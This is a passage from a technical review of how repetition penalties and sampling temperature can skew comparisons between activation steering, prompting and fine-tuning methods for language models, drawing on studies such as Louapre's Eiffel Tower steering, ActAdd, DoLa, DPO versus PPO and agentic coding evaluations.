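His list of future work mentions that about 20% of prompts have at least one mark of 0, which gives a rough idea of the final score. He doesn't say which version of steering this describes, but it can't be the first, where the share was at least 56%. If it describes one of the improved versions, that version's average overall score is between 0.8 and 1.6, a large improvement on 0.44 but still short of 1.67.

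We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the penalty and how much from the lower temperature. Louapre plausibly credits the penalty with the drop in repetition, but temperature also affects repetition. The most likely tokens inside a loop are the repeated ones, so lowering the temperature alone might have made the loops worse. In that case, the penalty reduced repetition more than the combined result shows. The lower temperature could also have fixed some of the awkward phrasing by making odd word choices less likely. Running the model once with only the lower temperature and once with only the penalty would separate the two effects.

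Clamping complicates the result less, because the chart shows clamping with and without the new decoding. The difference between those two bars is the effect of decoding on a clamped model. But the difference between the final score and the original 0.44 combines the effects of clamping and decoding. Louapre reports no test of the new decoding on a model steered by adding instead of clamping.

### The prompted model kept its old settings

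Louapre appears not to have rerun the prompted model under the new settings. His charts have a single bar for prompting, which stays the same as he adds new versions of steering, and he mentions no second run.

| Method | Original decoding | Temperature 0.5, penalty 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.67 | no run reported |
| Steering by adding | 0.44 | no run reported |
| Steering by clamping | better on concept than adding | better on fluency than under the original decoding |

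The final comparison therefore tests prompting under the original decoding settings and steering under settings that Louapre chose to help it. Steering also got more tuning. Louapre swept over steering strengths, chose between adding and clamping, changed the decoding and searched over several features, but used a single handwritten instruction for prompting. Both differences should favour steering, and prompting still won, so they don't undermine the ranking.

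The mismatch does matter if the question is whether decoding affects steering more than prompting. Louapre showed that the new settings help a steered model, but he didn't measure their effect on a prompted one. The prompted answers had a fluency of 1.55, which left some room to improve, so a lower temperature might have helped them too. Their overall score could have risen by at most 0.33, to the maximum of 2.

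The penalty might also have hurt the prompted model. In the library Louapre used, the penalty applies by default to words in the prompt as well as in the answer. Unlike the steered model's system prompt, the prompted model's instructions contain the words "Eiffel Tower", so the penalty would have made even the first mention in its answer less likely. A penalty of 1.1 is mild and the instruction is emphatic, so the effect may be negligible, but we can't know without testing it.

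### A strength chosen for shorter answers

Louapre chose the steering strength using answers of at most 256 tokens, then evaluated it on answers of up to 512. The concept score rose from about 0.75 to 1.03, and fluency fell from about 1.0 to 0.78. Longer answers would explain both changes, since they give the model more room to mention the tower and to fall into a loop. Part of the difference may be chance, because the sweep used only 50 prompts. Still, a sweep at 512 tokens might have led to a lower strength.

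The new decoding could instead raise the best steering strength, because a penalty that stops loops can make stronger steering usable. Louapre reports no new strength sweep for the single feature after changing the decoding, so his result may understate how much the new settings can help steering.

Louapre's later experiments suggest that the understatement is small. He suspected that one feature captured only part of the concept, so he tried steering with two features, in layers 15 and 19, and then with eight features across four layers. He set the strengths with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next strengths to try. Fluency and relevance improved, the concept score fell slightly, and the overall score was only slightly better than with one feature. Setting the strength in layer 19 to zero turns two-feature steering back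 into single-feature steering, so a perfect search would have done at least as well as the best strength for the layer 15 feature alone. The small gain therefore suggests that retuning that feature would not have helped much either. But the search was imperfect, and Louapre thinks noise in the scores may have hidden the true optimum.

### One concept on one model

With 400 answers per method, Louapre calculates that a difference of 14% of a standard deviation is statistically significant. The gap between 0.44 and 1.67 is far larger. But the calculation only accounts for the choice of instructions. A different landmark, or a less concrete concept such as politeness, might need a different steering strength and respond differently to a penalty, and collecting more answers about the Eiffel Tower would not test this.

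Louapre describes his results as more encouraging than those of AxBench, where SAE steering scored about 0.2, but he warns that the two aren't directly comparable because the models, concepts and SAEs differ. The prompting scores support this warning, since they also rose, from an average of 0.894 in AxBench to 1.67 here. Prompting's lead over SAE steering grew from about 0.73 to 1.23, so the higher steering score doesn't show that steering has caught up with prompting. The Eiffel Tower may be an easier target than "references to rental services and associated equipment" for any method, and GPT-OSS may give higher scores than GPT-4o-mini when used as the judge.

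Prompting also leads steering on Llama models for goals other than the Eiffel Tower. *Mind the Coherence Gap* tested ten steering goals on the 8B and 70B versions, with a judge that scored behaviour and coherence separately. Prompting ranked at or near the top, and steering on its own made the answers less coherent.

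## Repetition penalties: the same number is not the same strength

Louapre's repetition penalty of 1.1 can't be compared with the 1.45 used in the study of affective representations without knowing the models' logits, because the usual penalty lowers a large logit more than a small one. Its effect also depends on any constant added to all the logits, which otherwise has no influence on the text. The same setting can therefore be weak on one model and strong on another, and its strength may also differ between a steered and a prompted version of one model.

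### Dividing and subtracting

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced the usual repetition penalty in *CTRL* to help a model get facts right without repeating itself. When asked for the capital of Australia, a good model gives Canberra the highest probability but gives some to Melbourne and Sydney too, so random sampling will sometimes name the wrong city. Greedy decoding names Canberra but tends to fall into loops. They therefore decoded almost greedily and, at every step, divided the logits of all tokens generated so far by a number θ, recommending a value of about 1.2.

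Division lowers only positive logits. With θ = 1.2, a logit of 6 falls to 5, but a logit of −6 rises to −5, so a token becomes more likely because the model has already used it. According to Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, a user reported this to Hugging Face in 2019, and the library has since treated the two cases differently:

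z′ = z/θ if z ≥ 0, and z′ = z·θ if z < 0

Here z is the logit of a token already in the text, and θ = 1 means no penalty. Hollows found the same rule in vLLM, in llama.cpp (a popular program for running models on ordinary computers) and in twelve other programs.

Presence and frequency penalties subtract instead. In the formulas that *MAGA-Bench* (2026) sets side by side, the probability of a used token becomes

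p_i ∝ exp(z_i/T − α) with a presence penalty α

p_i ∝ exp(z_i/T − β·f_i) with a frequency penalty β

where f_i is the number of times the token has appeared. With α = 1, a used token's probability relative to an unused one falls to 37% of what it was, whatever the logits are. With β = 1, it falls to 37% after one use and to 0.7% after five. The frequency penalty therefore grows while a loop continues, whereas the presence and repetition penalties don't depend on how often a token has appeared.

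These formulas subtract the penalty after dividing the logit by the temperature. Hollows subtracts it before dividing, which gives the same result at temperature 1. But at temperature 0.5, subtracting 1 before the division has the same effect as subtracting 2 after it. Anyone reproducing a subtractive penalty at another temperature needs to know which order the software uses.

### A shift that matters only to the penalty

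Adding the same constant c to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels in the softmax:

exp(z_i + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c) = e^c·exp(z_i) / (e^c·Σ_j exp(z_j)) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training adjusts a model through these probabilities, so it doesn't determine where the logits lie relative to zero. The repetition penalty does depend on where they lie. Suppose a token already in the text has a logit of 10, the highest logit among unused tokens is 9, and θ is 1.1.

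| Constant added to all logits | Used token | Used token after the penalty | Unused rival | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0 | −1 | used token |
| 0 | 10 | 9.09 | 9 | used token |
| +5 | 15 | 13.64 | 14 | unused rival |

Without a penalty, all three rows describe the same model. The penalty lowers the used token's logit by 0 in the first row, 0.91 in the second and 1.36 in the third, which is enough to change the greedy choice. For a positive logit z, the reduction is z(1 − 1/θ), so it grows with z. A presence penalty of 0.5 would subtract 0.5 from the used token's logit in every row, and the used token would stay ahead in all three.

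### What the shift does to real text

Hollows tested this on five models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each model continued 200 openings from Wikipedia articles twice, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted, writing 200 tokens per opening with greedy decoding. Without a penalty, and also with a presence penalty of 1, each model's two runs matched at all 40,000 positions. With a repetition penalty of θ = 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed, depending on the model.

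The percentages overstate how often the shift changes an individual choice. Once two texts differ in one token, they continue from different contexts, and about 99% of the later positions differ too. On four of the models, though, all 200 texts diverged early, typically between the fourth and tenth token. On the fifth, GPT-2, 180 texts diverged, with a median first difference at token 62. The differences alone don't show that either text is worse.

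A shift of 5 in either direction is well within the range of real models. Hollows measured the median logit of the most likely token in several models. The last two columns of the table below show the result of applying the penalty formula to a token that has that logit and has already appeared.

| Model | Median top logit | Taken away at θ = 1.1 | Taken away at θ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 13.3 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
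| StarCoder2 7B | 18.8 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 19.7 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 24.8 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| GPT-2 | −161.4 | 16.1 | 48.4 |

By this calculation, a penalty of 1.1 on Qwen2.5-Coder is about as strong as 1.2 on GPT-2 Large. GPT-2 is an extreme case, with top logits that range from about −230 to +150 depending on the position in the text.

The shift also changes how far the penalty pushes a model away from what it would otherwise write. Hollows scored the penalised texts by their log-probability under the unpenalised model. For GPT-2 Large at θ = 1.3, the penalty lowered this log-probability by 235 nats (units of log-probability) over 200 tokens. After a shift that moved the median top logit to zero, where the penalty is weakest, the same θ lowered it by only 57 nats.

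### Text that has to repeat itself

Repetition penalties also discourage repetition that is correct. A file in JSON, a common format for structured data, has to repeat quotation marks, commas and brackets, but the penalty makes each of them less likely after its first use. Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder 7B write JSON for 200 real-world schemas, which specify the fields a file must contain. Without a penalty, 97% of the files were valid, compared with 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and only 23% at θ = 1.3. Most of the files still valid at θ = 1.3 were for schemas with no required fields, which need little punctuation.

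The collapse between 1.1 and 1.3 follows from the formula. If a used token with logit z leads an unused rival by a gap g, the penalty reverses the greedy choice when

g < z(1 − 1/θ)

For a bracket with a logit of 20, the penalty reverses the ranking if the gap to the other candidate is below 1.8 at θ = 1.1, or below 4.6 at θ = 1.3. With only two candidates, those gaps correspond to probabilities of about 86% and 99% for the bracket. So at θ = 1.3, the penalty can reverse the ranking even when the bracket's probability is almost 99%. On code written by StarCoder2, checking whether the gap was below the threshold predicted the reversals with a balanced accuracy of 0.999 over 48,919 positions.

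A penalty of 1.1 harmed code much more than JSON. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 59% without a penalty and 47% with θ = 1.1. The harm from a penalty could therefore depend on the target behaviour in a comparison of intervention methods. For example, one AxBench concept is the syntax of C and C++, and a model can't write much C without repeating semicolons and brackets, whereas it needs to mention an animal or a landmark only once.

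The software can matter too. At θ = 1.3, the share of valid JSON was similar in Hugging Face's library (23%), vLLM (24%) and llama.cpp (29%). But by default llama.cpp penalises only tokens that appeared among the last 64, and with that setting the share fell to 12%. Hollows attributes this to the penalty being concentrated on recent punctuation.

### Penalising probabilities instead of logits

Hollows also tested a normalised penalty, which multiplies the logarithm of a used token's probability p by θ. Since θ·log p = log p^θ, this replaces p with p^θ, and the software then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. Adding a constant to the logits doesn't change p, so it can't change the penalty either, and no tokens differed in the shift experiment.

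With the normalised penalty at θ = 1.3, 97% of the JSON files were valid again. But at the same θ, this penalty suppresses repetition much less than the ordinary one, so the comparison isn't fair. Hollows therefore found, for each model, the normalised θ that left the same share of repeated tokens as the ordinary penalty. Matching an ordinary θ of 1.1 took 2.51 for Pythia 2.8B, 5.50 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B and 6.63 for Qwen2.5-Coder, so no single conversion factor works for all three.

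The normalised penalty often couldn't match stronger ordinary penalties. In four of the seven models it couldn't match an ordinary penalty of 1.15 or more, and it matched 1.3 only in GPT-2 Large. This is because p^θ stays close to one when p is close to one. If a looping token has probability 0.99 and an unused rival has 0.01, the normalised penalty changes the greedy choice only when θ exceeds log 0.01 / log 0.99, or about 458.

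This could be a serious limitation for steered text, since strong steering can produce such confident loops. A subtractive penalty would have to exceed 4.6 to break the loop in this example. vLLM caps presence and frequency penalties at 2, so a presence penalty couldn't break the loop there, but a frequency penalty of 2 would once the token had been used three times. Hollows expected matching to fail in models with more confident loops but found this was false, so the differences between models remain unexplained.

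When the two penalties suppressed repetition equally, Hollows found no significant difference in quality, although the test on open-ended prose had only 16 prompts. Hugging Face's library uses both versions, so the same setting has a different effect depending on the decoding method. The library applies the penalty to raw logits in greedy decoding and sampling, but to log-probabilities in beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each step.

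### The zero point under steering and fine-tuning

Hollows didn't compare intervention methods, so any consequences for such comparisons are inferred. One possible consequence is that a method shifts the logits, which would make the same θ a stronger penalty under one method than under another.

The model computes each token's logit from its final activation and a list of weights for that token. Steering at an earlier layer changes the final activation. If part of that change points along the average of the tokens' weight lists, that part raises or lowers all the logits together. This shift doesn't affect unpenalised text, but it changes the strength of a repetition penalty. Fine-tuning can also shift the logits this way because training doesn't keep their zero point fixed. Prompting changes the activations too, so it may have the same effect.

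If steering raised all logits by 5 and prompting didn't, the two methods would correspond to the "+5" and "0" rows of the example above. At θ = 1.1, the steered model would switch to the unused token and the prompted model would keep the used one, even though the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities was the same in both models before the penalty.

It is unclear how large these shifts are in practice. Hollows ran the shift experiment on Qwen2.5 7B before and after instruction tuning, and 92% of the tokens differed in each case. Both versions are therefore sensitive to an artificial shift, but the experiment didn't measure how far the tuning itself had moved the logits. An easy way to find out would be to record the logits of already used tokens under each intervention method.

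### Words that are already in the prompt

The repetition penalty in Hugging Face's library also applies to words in the prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower" in Louapre's instructions, which could put prompting at a disadvantage. In April 2025 the library added an option to exclude the prompt (alex-jw-brooks, 2025), but left it off by default. According to its documentation, vLLM's repetition penalty also covers the prompt, while its presence and frequency penalties cover only generated text.

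Readers of a methods section could easily miss this because Hugging Face's description of the setting, copied in wassname (2026), *hf transformers repetition penalty*, refers users to the paper by Keskar and colleagues, which defines its penalty only for generated tokens.

Suppose a model is prompted to mention a lighthouse while answering a question about bread, and at some point "lighthouse" has a logit of 20 and "bag" has 19. With only these two candidates and temperature 1, "lighthouse" has a probability of 73%. But the word is in the prompt, so a penalty of 1.1 lowers its logit to 18.18 and its probability to 31%, and greedy decoding would choose "bag". A model steered or fine-tuned to mention lighthouses has only the question about bread in its prompt, so with the same two logits, its first "lighthouse" keeps its 73% probability.

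Once the output has mentioned the word, the penalty applies to it under every method. But if the judging criterion requires only one clear reference to the topic, the first mention is what matters. Longer prompts also subject more words to the penalty, including ordinary ones like "the" and "every". The prompts that GPT-4o-mini wrote for AxBench would therefore cause more words to be penalized than a one-line instruction would.

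The effect could still be small. A clear instruction may outweigh the penalty, and the penalty applies to tokens, while different forms of a word are often different tokens. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, point out that GPT-2 represents "weddings" after a space as one token but splits "Weddings" at the start of a text into three. A penalty on "lighthouses" in the prompt might therefore leave "lighthouse" in the answer untouched. An experimenter could measure the effect by running the prompted model twice, once with the penalty counting the prompt's tokens and once without.

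### ActAdd and its frequency penalty

Turner and colleagues used a frequency penalty with steering as early as 2023. Their method, ActAdd, takes the difference between the activations for two short texts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In one experiment, they steered GPT-2 XL towards weddings and had it continue "I went up to my friend and said" for 40 tokens. They set the temperature to 1, top-p to 0.3 and the frequency penalty to 1. The forum version, *ActAdd Steering Language Models without Optimization*, adds that they tried all 48 layers, with 200 continuations for each setting. At the best layer, more than 90% of the continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering.

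A top-p of 0.3 makes sampling nearly greedy, because the most likely token becomes the only candidate whenever its probability is at least 0.3. This encourages loops, so it made sense to add a repetition penalty, much as Keskar and colleagues had combined their own penalty with near-greedy decoding.

The penalty was large compared with the effect of the steering. Turner and colleagues measured how much the wedding vector changed the log-probabilities of individual tokens in web text. On average, it raised "wedding" by 1.03 and "bride" by 1.62. A frequency penalty of 1 subtracts 1 for each time a token has been used, so it would cancel nearly all of the average increase for "wedding" after one use and more than all of the increase for "bride" after two. The increase at a particular point in a continuation may be much larger or smaller than these averages, but besides preventing endless loops,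 the penalty clearly also made the model more likely to move on to other words.

Turner and colleagues also measured success by the average number of wedding-related words per continuation. A repetition penalty could lower this number by preventing a second "wedding", or raise it by replacing a loop of unrelated words with a sentence about a bride. They advised that a higher frequency penalty may help if words from the steering vector appear too often. In a comparison, following this advice would mean tuning the decoding settings for steering.

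The wedding experiment compared steering only with no steering. In a separate test on reducing toxic language, Turner and colleagues also compared steering with prompting, but they took the prompting result from an earlier paper. On the OPT model, prompting had a toxicity of 0.200 and a perplexity of 54.3, while ActAdd had 0.112 and 13.8. If the earlier paper used different decoding settings, those could explain part of these gaps. The perplexity gap is especially doubtful because near-greedy text tends to have low perplexity whatever the intervention method.

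### DoLa: a penalty that helped one method and hurt another

In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) found that a repetition penalty had opposite effects on their own method and the baseline. DoLa is meant to make a model more factual. It uses the model's activations to change the choice of tokens, but doesn't add anything to them. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) count it as steering in *Steering off Course*.

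DoLa rests on the idea that facts emerge in a model's later layers. If the text calls for the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" may be likely from the early layers on, while "Olympia" becomes likely only towards the end. At each step, DoLa converts the activations of an early layer into token probabilities and compares them with the final ones. Each token gets the score

F_i = log(q_i / e_i)

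where q_i is its final probability and e_i its early one. To keep out absurd choices, DoLa considers only tokens whose final probability is at least a tenth of the highest.

Chuang and colleagues noticed that DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning, so they added a repetition penalty of 1.2. They then tried several penalties on questions that take several steps to answer (StrategyQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The penalty improved DoLa's results but made ordinary decoding worse, so its effect depended on the method, although they show the size of this difference only in charts. Contrastive decoding, which compares a large model with a smaller one, improved slightly but stayed below ordinary decoding.

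Chuang and colleagues list a repetition penalty of 1.2 among their general settings without saying which methods it applied to, so it isn't clear whether ordinary decoding also had the penalty in their main comparison.

| LLaMA model | StrategyQA, ordinary | StrategyQA, DoLa | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 60.1 | 64.1 | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| 13B | 66.6 | 67.6 | 16.7 | 18.0 |
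| 33B | 69.9 | 72.1 | 33.8 | 35.5 |
| 65B | 70.5 | 72.9 | 51.2 | 54.0 |

DoLa leads ordinary decoding in seven of the eight comparisons, by 1 to 4 points. These leads are reasonable evidence for DoLa if ordinary decoding ran without the repetition penalty, because each method then had a setting that suited it. If ordinary decoding ran with the penalty, the penalty lowered its scores and could account for some of the leads.

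The penalty may affect DoLa and ordinary decoding differently because of the numbers it acts on. In ordinary decoding, these are raw logits, and a token that has already appeared and has a logit of 20 loses 3.3 at θ = 1.2. In DoLa, they are presumably the scores F. A token whose probability rises from 0.45 in the early layer to 0.9 in the final one has a score of 0.69 and loses only 0.12. If its probability rises from 0.001 to 0.9, its score is 6.8 and it loses 1.1. The same θ could therefore have been a moderate penalty for DoLa and a strong one for ordinary decoding. A strong penalty would be harmful in mathematics, where a solution has to repeat the numbers in the problem. Chuang and colleagues used Hugging Face's library, which penalizes those numbers from the start of the solution.

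*Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (2025) adapts DoLa to T5, an older type of language model, and keeps the repetition penalty at 1.2 to prevent loops. But it calculates scores differently, by adding a multiple of the difference between the final and early logits to the final logits. These scores can be much larger than the log-ratios in the original method, so the same penalty can be correspondingly stronger.

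Da Silva and colleagues retested DoLa on ten models, but only on multiple-choice tasks, where the model generates no text and needs no penalty. DoLa clearly helped the first LLaMA model and, on one of the two tasks, Pythia. On the other models it made little difference or did harm. Some of the original gain also came from the scoring method. On one measure of truthfulness, the 7B LLaMA model scored 0.41 without DoLa, and Chuang and colleagues reported 0.64 with it. Chuang and colleagues had added up the scores F without first converting them to probabilities with a softmax, which can favour answers because of their length. Da Silva and colleagues used the softmax and got 0.52 with DoLa.

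DoLa's weakness on newer models therefore can't be due to the penalty. The retest doesn't show whether a penalty still helps DoLa and hurts ordinary decoding when those models write their own answers, because Da Silva and colleagues left out the written-answer version of the truthfulness test. That version relied on a GPT-3 grader that OpenAI no longer offers.

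## Temperature: rankings under greedy decoding and under sampling

Temperature rescales every logit at every step, whereas a repetition penalty changes only the logits of tokens already in the text. The rescaling includes whatever an intervention method has added to the logits, so a steering strength that works at one temperature may be too weak or too strong at another. Most measurements across temperatures come from studies of fine-tuning. In one, a fine-tuned model beats its base model under sampling but loses to it under greedy decoding.

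### Why the best strength depends on the temperature

Suppose steering adds αΔ to the logits z, where Δ says which tokens it favours and α is the strength. Sampling then uses

p_i ∝ exp((z_i + αΔ_i)/T)

At T = 0.5, the steering term counts twice as much as at T = 1, but so do the model's own preferences. In the earlier bread example, "bag" had a logit of 2, "box" 1 and "lighthouse" 0. If steering raises only "lighthouse", its probability is:

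| Strength α | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 2% | never chosen |
| 1 | 21% | 11% | never chosen |
| 1.5 | 31% | 24% | never chosen |
| 2.5 | 55% | 71% | always chosen |
| 4 | 84% | 98% | always chosen |

Suppose the answers are best when "lighthouse" is chosen one such time in five, so that it appears without taking over. That requires a steering strength α of 0.93 at T = 1 and 1.37 at T = 0.5. An experimenter who kept 0.93 after lowering the temperature would get "lighthouse" only 9% of the time and might conclude that steering is weak. If the target were four times in five, the same change in temperature would require lowering the strength from 3.70 to 2.76. Under greedy decoding, no strength gives one in five at this step, because the word switches from never to always being chosen as α passes 2.

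Halving the steering strength along with the temperature doesn't restore the original distribution either. It gives (z + 0.5αΔ)/0.5 = 2z + αΔ, so the steering term returns to its original size but the unsteered logits z are still doubled.

All this is exact only if the intervention shifts the logits directly. Steering usually happens at an earlier layer, and the later layers transform the added vector nonlinearly, so doubling the steering strength doesn't exactly double the change in the logits. The approximation should be reasonable for weak steering and poor for strong steering. Temperature also changes which words the model picks, and those words affect all later logits.

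The search for a steering strength has to be repeated when the temperature changes, just as it would in AxBench if a penalty were added. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses a binary search to find the highest strength at which a grader model still rates the text as coherent. If a lower temperature kept the text coherent at higher strengths, the same search would return a higher value. Prompting also changes the logits, but it has no comparable number to retune.

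### DPO and PPO on forum summaries

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) compared two fine-tuning methods at temperatures from 0 to 1. Both methods learn from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the language model to write answers that score highly under a separate reward model, which predicts people's choices. DPO, which the paper introduced, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model, by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

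In theory, both methods aim for the same model:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is a whole answer, π_ref is the model before this training, r is the reward, and β sets how close the new model must stay to π_ref. Taking logarithms gives log π_ref + r/β plus a constant, which has the same form as z + αΔ, with 1/β as the strength. The parallel is loose because software applies temperature to each token, not to whole answers. But if both methods had reached this optimum with the same reward, temperature would have affected them equally.

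Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO at different temperatures on the task of summarising Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged each summary against one written by a person. At temperature 0, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%. As the temperature rose, DPO's win rate held up much better, while PPO's could fall to the level of the original GPT-J. The paper plots the curves without listing the values in between, but the gap clearly grew well beyond the initial four points.

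They also had people compare several kinds of summaries with those of PPO at temperature 0:

| Opponent of PPO at temperature 0 | Wins, human judges | Wins, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO at temperature 0.25 | 58% | 54% |
| Starting model at temperature 0.25 | 43% | 32% |
| PPO at temperature 1 | 17% | 12% |

In the last row, the PPO model's summaries at temperature 1 lost five times out of six to the same model's summaries at another temperature. The starting model at temperature 0.25 did much better against the same opponent, so someone who ran the two models at these temperatures could easily have concluded that PPO training had made the summaries worse.

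DPO's lead doesn't depend on such a mismatch, because DPO was ahead even when PPO ran at its best temperature. Its greater robustness to temperature is less certain. When Rafailov and colleagues applied the same models to news articles, DPO's win rate fell from 36% at temperature 0 to 31% at 0.25, while PPO's fell from 26% to 23%, so the gap shrank slightly over this small range.

### Later comparisons of DPO and PPO

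Later work has not consistently reproduced the ranking or the shape of the curves. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained models with both methods on the same data and found PPO better on average. PPO was 2.9 points better on coding and 1.3 points better on reasoning, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, returned to the Reddit task with a 1-billion-parameter model. DPO again improved as the temperature fell, but PPO got worse, the opposite of the 2023 result. They suggest that PPO does worse at low temperatures because it was trained on answers sampled at temperature 1. This is plausible, but their evidence is weaker than it looks because they compared the methods with each other at each temperature. When DPO improves, PPO's win rate against it falls even if PPO's summaries stay the same. Rafailov and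 colleagues had avoided this problem by comparing both methods with a fixed set of human summaries.

*TUR-DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, reports win rates on a dataset of chatbot conversations:

| Temperature | DPO | PPO | TUR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 67.3 |
| 0.5 | 65.5 | 68.5 | 67.9 |
| 0.7 | 63.8 | 66.9 | 66.8 |
| 0.9 | 61.2 | 64.0 | 65.1 |

PPO leads DPO by about 3 points at every temperature, so DPO is no more robust to temperature here. The new variant trails PPO slightly at the three lower temperatures but leads it by 1.1 points at 0.9, so which of these two ranks higher in a single-temperature test depends on the temperature chosen.

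*GOPO* (2026) compares a new reinforcement learning method with an established one, GRPO, at temperatures 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and at seven points during the training of each of two models. On Reddit summaries, the new method's win rate never falls below 50%. On general chat, the leads are small, and the new method is ahead at some temperatures and behind at others in 8 of the 14 comparisons. Neither high nor low temperatures consistently favour it, so most of these reversals are probably noise.

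Rankings with a clearer leader may be more stable across temperatures. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) compares three methods related to DPO on the Reddit task. Lower temperatures gave better summaries, and the paper's own method led at every temperature tested.

### Mathematical reasoning under a common protocol

Chance makes the effect of temperature on mathematical reasoning harder to measure. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged over several random seeds when they found 15-point changes in accuracy between temperatures 0 and 1, but the competition sets are small. On AIME'24, which has only 30 questions, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, and accuracy could vary by up to 15 points across twenty runs that differed only in the seed.

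Averaging over ten seeds reduces this noise, but the reported spreads imply that a standard error of about 1.5 to 2 points remains on AIME'24. Even if temperature had no effect, the best and worst of eleven temperatures would differ by about 5 or 6 points. A 15-point change is therefore mostly a real effect of temperature, but a 5-point change may be noise.

Higher temperatures tended to give better peak accuracy but less stable scores. Changing top-p moved accuracy by up to 8 points, and higher values were generally better, with no loss of stability. Models did best with a prompt written for mathematics in their own chat template, and instruction-tuned models in particular did worse without a template. Switching computing clusters changed one model's AIME'24 score by up to 8 points.

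Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models under a common protocol. They used the best temperature and top-p for each model, and ran ten seeds on the smallest benchmarks. This table shows some of the results. AIME'25 is a newer competition, and MATH500 has 500 questions.

| Model | Training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | supervised fine-tuning | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
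| Open-RS3 | RL on R1-Distill | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| FastCuRL | RL on R1-Distill | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | RL on R1-Distill | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | standard instruction tuning | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero 7B | RL on the base model | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |
| OpenThinker 7B | supervised fine-tuning on Qwen Instruct | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

R1-Distill was trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, and several teams had reported that RL improved it further. The Open-RS team had claimed gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the new runs showed no significant gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly. This seems too strict, since FastCuRL scores higher than DeepScaleR on three of the six benchmarks they used.

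RL improved base models that had received no instruction tuning, but usually no more than ordinary instruction tuning did. The exception was Open Reasoner Zero. Hochlehnert and colleagues say it beat the instruction-tuned model on every benchmark, but in their own results it scored lower on Minerva (31.6 against 34.9).

The supervised models improved more and kept more of their gains on AIME'25. But they learned from reasoning written by stronger models, while the RL models learned from their own attempts. The results therefore show which training recipes worked, but they don't establish that supervised fine-tuning is better in general.

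Temperature probably doesn't explain why the Open-RS gains disappeared, because the Open-RS team and DeepSeek had both tested their models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Seeds, software and hardware are more likely causes, but the common protocol changed several of these at once, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

Two papers on training reasoning models checked for seed noise, but neither varied the temperature in these checks. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), averages over eight answers per question differed by no more than 1.4 points between three seeds. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) averaged 32 answers per question, also with three seeds, and found the variation small compared with the differences between training methods.

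### A coding agent that loses its lead under greedy decoding

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that decoding settings can reverse a ranking. It compares Qwen3-32B with DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned to fix software. Each model tried to resolve 500 real bug reports and feature requests, and automated tests checked the results. The models worked through two scaffolds, programs that let a model run commands and read the output. Each figure below is the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over ten complete runs.

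| Scaffold | Decoding | Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| r2e-gym | recommended | 23.9 | 34.4 |
| r2e-gym | greedy | 22.3 | 19.2 |
| nano-agent | recommended | 16.4 | 31.4 |
| nano-agent | greedy | 16.4 | 20.4 |

On r2e-gym, fine-tuning appears to raise the score by 10.5 points under the recommended settings and lower it by 3.1 points under greedy decoding. Run-to-run chance probably doesn't explain the reversal, because the 3.1-point difference has a standard error of about 0.7 over repeated runs. On nano-agent, the fine-tuned model stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 15 points to 4.

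The recommended temperature was 0.6 for Qwen and 1.0 for DeepSWE. On r2e-gym, one model wins when each uses its recommended settings, and the other wins when both use greedy decoding. Both comparisons are valid, but they measure different things.

Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned model's higher scores at temperature 1 to the exploration that randomness allows. This doesn't explain why the base model gained so little from sampling. DeepSWE learned by RL, so it may have adapted to the varied attempts it sampled during training, but Bjarnason and colleagues didn't test this. Fine-tuning for code doesn't always make a model sensitive to temperature. A third model, Devstral-2, was also fine-tuned for coding tasks and scored about the same at temperatures 0 and 0.2 on both scaffolds.

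### Steering under greedy decoding and under sampling

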